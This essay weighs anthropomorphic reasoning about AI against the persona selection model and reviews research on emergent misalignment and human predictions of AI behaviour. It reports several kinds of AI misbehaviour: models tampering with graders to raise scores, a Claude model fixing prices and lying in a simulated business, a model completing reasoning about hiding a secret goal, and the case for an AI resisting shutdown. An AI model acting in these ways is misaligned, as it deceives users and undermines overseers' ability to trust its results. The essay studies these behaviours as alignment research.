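In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker turns the charge of anthropomorphism against people who fear an AI takeover. He argues that intelligence is distinct from having goals. In his view, human intelligence comes with goals such as dominating rivals because a competitive process produced it, and other intelligent systems need not have them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument in a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

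The charge of anthropomorphism succeeds against films in which robots resent their makers. Yudkowsky had made it himself in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he called that theme "outright silly." His own fear rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as survival and resources. A paperclip maximizer can use metal, energy and factories, and it can't make paperclips if somebody switches it off, so it could resist being switched off without any pride or rivalry. In 2001 he gave the example of a traffic controller whose only goal was to reduce congestion. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds because it didn't recognize that this was bad.

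Shared values first came up as a reason for hope in the comments on the 2008 essay, where a commenter called Roko suggested that a significant fraction of possible minds would approximate the same objective values. Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximizer and a cheesecake maximizer would both want to survive and to capture all the resources in the universe, and each would prefer the other dead. Roko countered that the drives towards self-preservation, acquisition, efficiency and creativity embody the best aspects of human civilization. That may be true within a civilization, but the two machines show that a shared drive for resources can make agents enemies.

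Pinker also calls the paperclip stories self-refuting, since they need an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its instructions meant. But the machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue a different goal, just as people can understand natural selection and still use contraception. Pinker's own principle that goals are separate from intelligence allows for this. He is more convincing when he doubts that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the universe without testing it. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether testing would be enough.

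Instrumental convergence also has limits. Resources help with almost any goal, but how ruthlessly an agent pursues them depends on how much it wants, what it is unwilling to do, and how powerful it is. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed cooperation among the strategies on which different minds would converge. Even an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity would find alliances useful while people were roughly its equals, and he expected this motive to cooperate to last until AIs could wipe people out.

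Another argument for selfish AI avoids Pinker's objection because it doesn't assume that intelligence brings selfishness. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems will compete and vary, so natural selection will tend to favour the selfish ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that developers select with foresight and can choose traits such as docility. Muir set a small precedent when he bred less violent hens by choosing which families to keep. Boudry and Friederich see more danger if AI systems "go feral" and escape that kind of selection. In a forum post, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry writes that Friederich is much more worried about the overall risk than he is.

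The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that AI not being "automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He wrote that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that premise plausible, but only because many governments would create such AIs on purpose.

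The 2008 argument supports only the weaker premise. It undercuts the expectation that an AI will behave well because a person would in its place, but it doesn't address the expectation that an AI will behave well because developers trained it carefully and tested it widely. Yudkowsky's 10-bit calculation doesn't establish the stronger premise either, because the 1,023 outcomes other than the good one could include an AI that does little as well as one that kills everyone. The proportions depend on the AI's goals and power.

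## Do AI systems trained on human text behave as people would?

In 2008, a commenter told Yudkowsky that he still had to show AI would be especially unlike us, and gave a reason to doubt that it would be. The commenter accepted that things which share causes with humans are more likely to resemble them, but pointed out that an AI could share many of those causes. A computer simulation of a scanned brain would start out as a particular person's brain, and a hand-programmed AI would start out as the kind of code that people write.

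Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would resemble us because its makers had succeeded in shaping it. That accounts for resemblance that designers intend, but the commenter was asking about resemblance that comes from the materials used to build an AI, whether or not anyone intends it.

Yudkowsky defines the error by a thing's "causal structure", meaning how it works, while the commenter was talking about where it comes from. A paperclip factory has human origins but works nothing like a brain, so the objection needs some reason why an AI's human origins would make it behave like a person. For language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, there is one, because their developers train them to predict enormous quantities of human writing.

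### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in detail for thinking about AI assistants in human terms. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, and credit the basic idea to several earlier writers.

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a language model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. People wrote most of that text, so good predictions depend on modelling what people want and believe. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story completed by a Claude model that had only been pre-trained. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. Marks and colleagues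 call the characters that a language model learns to simulate in this way "personas", and they include real people, fictional people and fictional robots.

In post-training, developers adjust the language model using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce helpful and accurate answers. According to the theory, this mostly determines which character the Assistant is. Each training example counts as evidence, making characters who would have given that answer more probable and others less probable.

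Marks and colleagues therefore recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant but are wary of applying it to the language model underneath. A reader can ask what David wants without supposing that the software wants a job. They also think developers should ask what sort of person would give an answer before reinforcing it. Training an assistant to falsely deny knowing its confidential instructions may make it more willing to lie in general. It would be safer to train it to say that it can't reveal them.

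If the theory is right, Yudkowsky's warning applies less to AI assistants than to foxes. Pre-training optimizes a model to predict what humans write, whereas natural selection never optimized for human behaviour. This supports anthropomorphism, but not optimism about how the assistant will behave, since the available personas include HAL 9000 and the Terminator, which Marks and colleagues worry about as role models. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of AI behaving badly to the pre-training text made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of AI behaving well made it behave better.

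### Sounding human

AI assistants often talk as if they were people. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order itself and said it was wearing a navy blazer and red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Developers are unlikely to have trained for this on purpose, so it probably came from the human text the model was trained on.

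A human manner is weak evidence about anything deeper, because a system that learned to write from people would sound like them whatever its goals were. It can even mislead. In one test, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a half-finished sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with a plan to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded that goal, and think the language model picked a likely secret for an AI character to have. If so, it was imitating the AI in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, or in the many stories like it.

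### Judging character from conduct

Better evidence comes from training an assistant on a narrow task and then testing it on something else. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also gave toxic responses to general prompts unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that the dialogue presented as educational.

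In one training example, a user asks for help finishing a program that collects insurance details for a medical app. The assistant fills in the missing lines with a function documented as unsafe for data from untrusted sources, and it doesn't tell the user about the danger.

The persona theory explains the result as an inference about character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before this training the language model assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 9% to it being careless and 1% to it being malicious. It is then trained on text in which the Assistant inserts a flaw that nobody asked for.

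| Kind of programmer | Probability before | Chance of inserting the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 22% |
| Careless | 9% | 30% | 66% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 12% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products, 0.041. For the malicious programmer, that is 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.041, or about 12%. One example has made malice about twelve times as probable, and a malicious character would also behave badly in conversations about other things.

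The same arithmetic explains a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers keep the insecure code but change the user's request to ask for it explicitly. Marks and colleagues report that a language model trained on these examples no longer becomes broadly misaligned. In the illustration, if all three programmers would supply the flaw on request, supplying it is no evidence of which one is at work, and the probability of malice stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

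One reader objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so if the models had stayed harmless, the theory's supporters could have said that the models had inferred a poorly trained programmer. One of the researchers who proposed the theory replied that the examples look worse than ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of them give every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. He added that malicious behaviour is still quite rare in the retrained models, and that the theory requires only that it become more common than before.

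The table partly supports both of them. After training, carelessness is the most likely explanation, as the reader said, but malice has also become more likely. The reader was right, though, that predicting a surprise supports a theory more than explaining it afterwards does. He found a second experiment by Betley's group harder to explain away. The group trained a language model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states.

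Wang and colleagues examined the internal activity of GPT-4o after training of this kind and found a pattern that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in its pre-training text. This makes it less likely that the talk of personas is only a metaphor.

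These results are good evidence that AI assistants generalize along human lines, in the sense that training changes a model the way seeing someone's behaviour might change an observer's opinion of them. A programmer who spent a month writing insecure code for money would presumably not start wanting to take over the world, but an observer might think worse of the programmer, and the language model changes in a similar way. To predict the effect of training, it helps to ask what the behaviour would suggest about a stranger, rather than how a person would respond to the same training.

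### Does the Assistant have human goals?

An assistant's aims are much harder to identify. One relevant behaviour is reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. OpenAI researchers reported that during one training run their models tampered with the grading system to get higher scores. They caught this partly because the models' written reasoning contained the words "let's hack." Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs.

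A human cheat would have done the same in both cases. Students steal exam answers, and companies have long formed illegal cartels. Anyone who expected these systems to behave like an honest employee was making Yudkowsky's mistake, but could have predicted the results by imagining a dishonest employee. The results fit both the persona theory and the view that training for a score finds whatever raises the score. A method of cheating that no human character would think of, or bother with, would fit only the second.

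Training can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples. In 2017, Silver and colleagues trained neural networks to play chess and Go better than any human. The networks started from random settings and used no human games, so they didn't learn their strategies by imitating people.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why assistants may be different. First, post-training may add little to what a language model has already learned. The evidence for this is mixed. Language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small ones seem to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second, simulating a character is a ready-made way to pursue goals, and training tends to reuse what already exists, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The first reason will probably weaken as developers do more post-training. But as of February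 2026, Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming less useful over the previous year, even though post-training grew a great deal in that time.

They are unsure whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything the system does. On one view, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the model is like an alien actor playing the Assistant, and could stop playing it in unusual circumstances.

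They also describe an intermediate view, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose a language model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case the system deceives the user but neither character says anything dishonest, and someone looking for signs of a guilty conscience would find none. The example is hypothetical, but a forecaster who asked how a person keeps a secret would miss this kind of solution.

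One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the language model writes for the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and then request either a probability calculation, which Claude likes, or a plan to poison a city's water, which it doesn't. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote the side that led to the calculation 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model without post-training typically gave each side about an even chance, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's dialogue. Supporters of each view can explain this result, and Marks and colleagues don't think their observations strongly favour any of the views.

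Behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the theory. Possible examples include language models claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or complying with harmful requests they would normally refuse when prompted with strings of near-gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these to limited ability. A novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C may not know better and still be trying to portray a person. That explanation is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but it could excuse almost any strange behaviour. The theory would be easier to test if its supporters specified in advance which oddities they would not attribute to incompetence.

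### Do people predict AI by consulting themselves?

Even if an assistant behaves like a character, users may imagine the wrong one. Yudkowsky's essay claims that people predict other processes by asking what they would do themselves, and several experiments have tested whether people do this with AI.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied how people judge AI's abilities. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and did no worse on the problems that people found hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on those problems. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of a second group, who predicted a human's performance. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an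 easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

In another experiment, participants could assign problems to a person or to the AI. People did better on the easy set (78% correct, against 66% for the AI), and the AI did far better on the hard set (66%, against 23% for people). After 60 rounds of practice with feedback, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both sets if it had a name and appeared to type its answers. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. So the human-like presentation made people's predictions worse.

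This kind of projection can also make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents mistakes made by a parenting-advice chatbot, most of whose answers are very useful. These answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. Of the parents who saw the bizarre ones, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other parents.

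*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that people generalize well from one answer to the next when the answers come from a human, but poorly when they come from a language model.

Those studies are about ability, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) comes closer to his claim. In the study, 300 Americans made nine economic decisions for small amounts of money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

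| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

People did best in the second row, where their own average was about 22 tokens from GPT-4o's and their predictions moved 4.4 tokens toward it, or 20% of the way. In the first row, they predicted that GPT-4o would bet slightly more than they did, but it bet much less.

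People expected GPT-4o to be much less generous to strangers than it was, but they were too hopeful about how it would play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Projection can explain both errors, while wishful thinking can't explain why people underestimated its generosity.

The results also show that a system trained on human text need not choose as the average human does. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers had it answer without any reasoning, so the numbers may not hold for newer systems. The results don't refute the persona theory, since a conspicuously fair-minded character would split evenly with a stranger, but they do show that the average person's behavior is a poor guide to what that character will do.

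Participants also projected their own tastes. Someone who bet ten tokens more than another participant in the first problem predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would bet almost four tokens more. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own tastes about as much as the first group, but their predictions were substantially more accurate, because other people's choices are much like their own.
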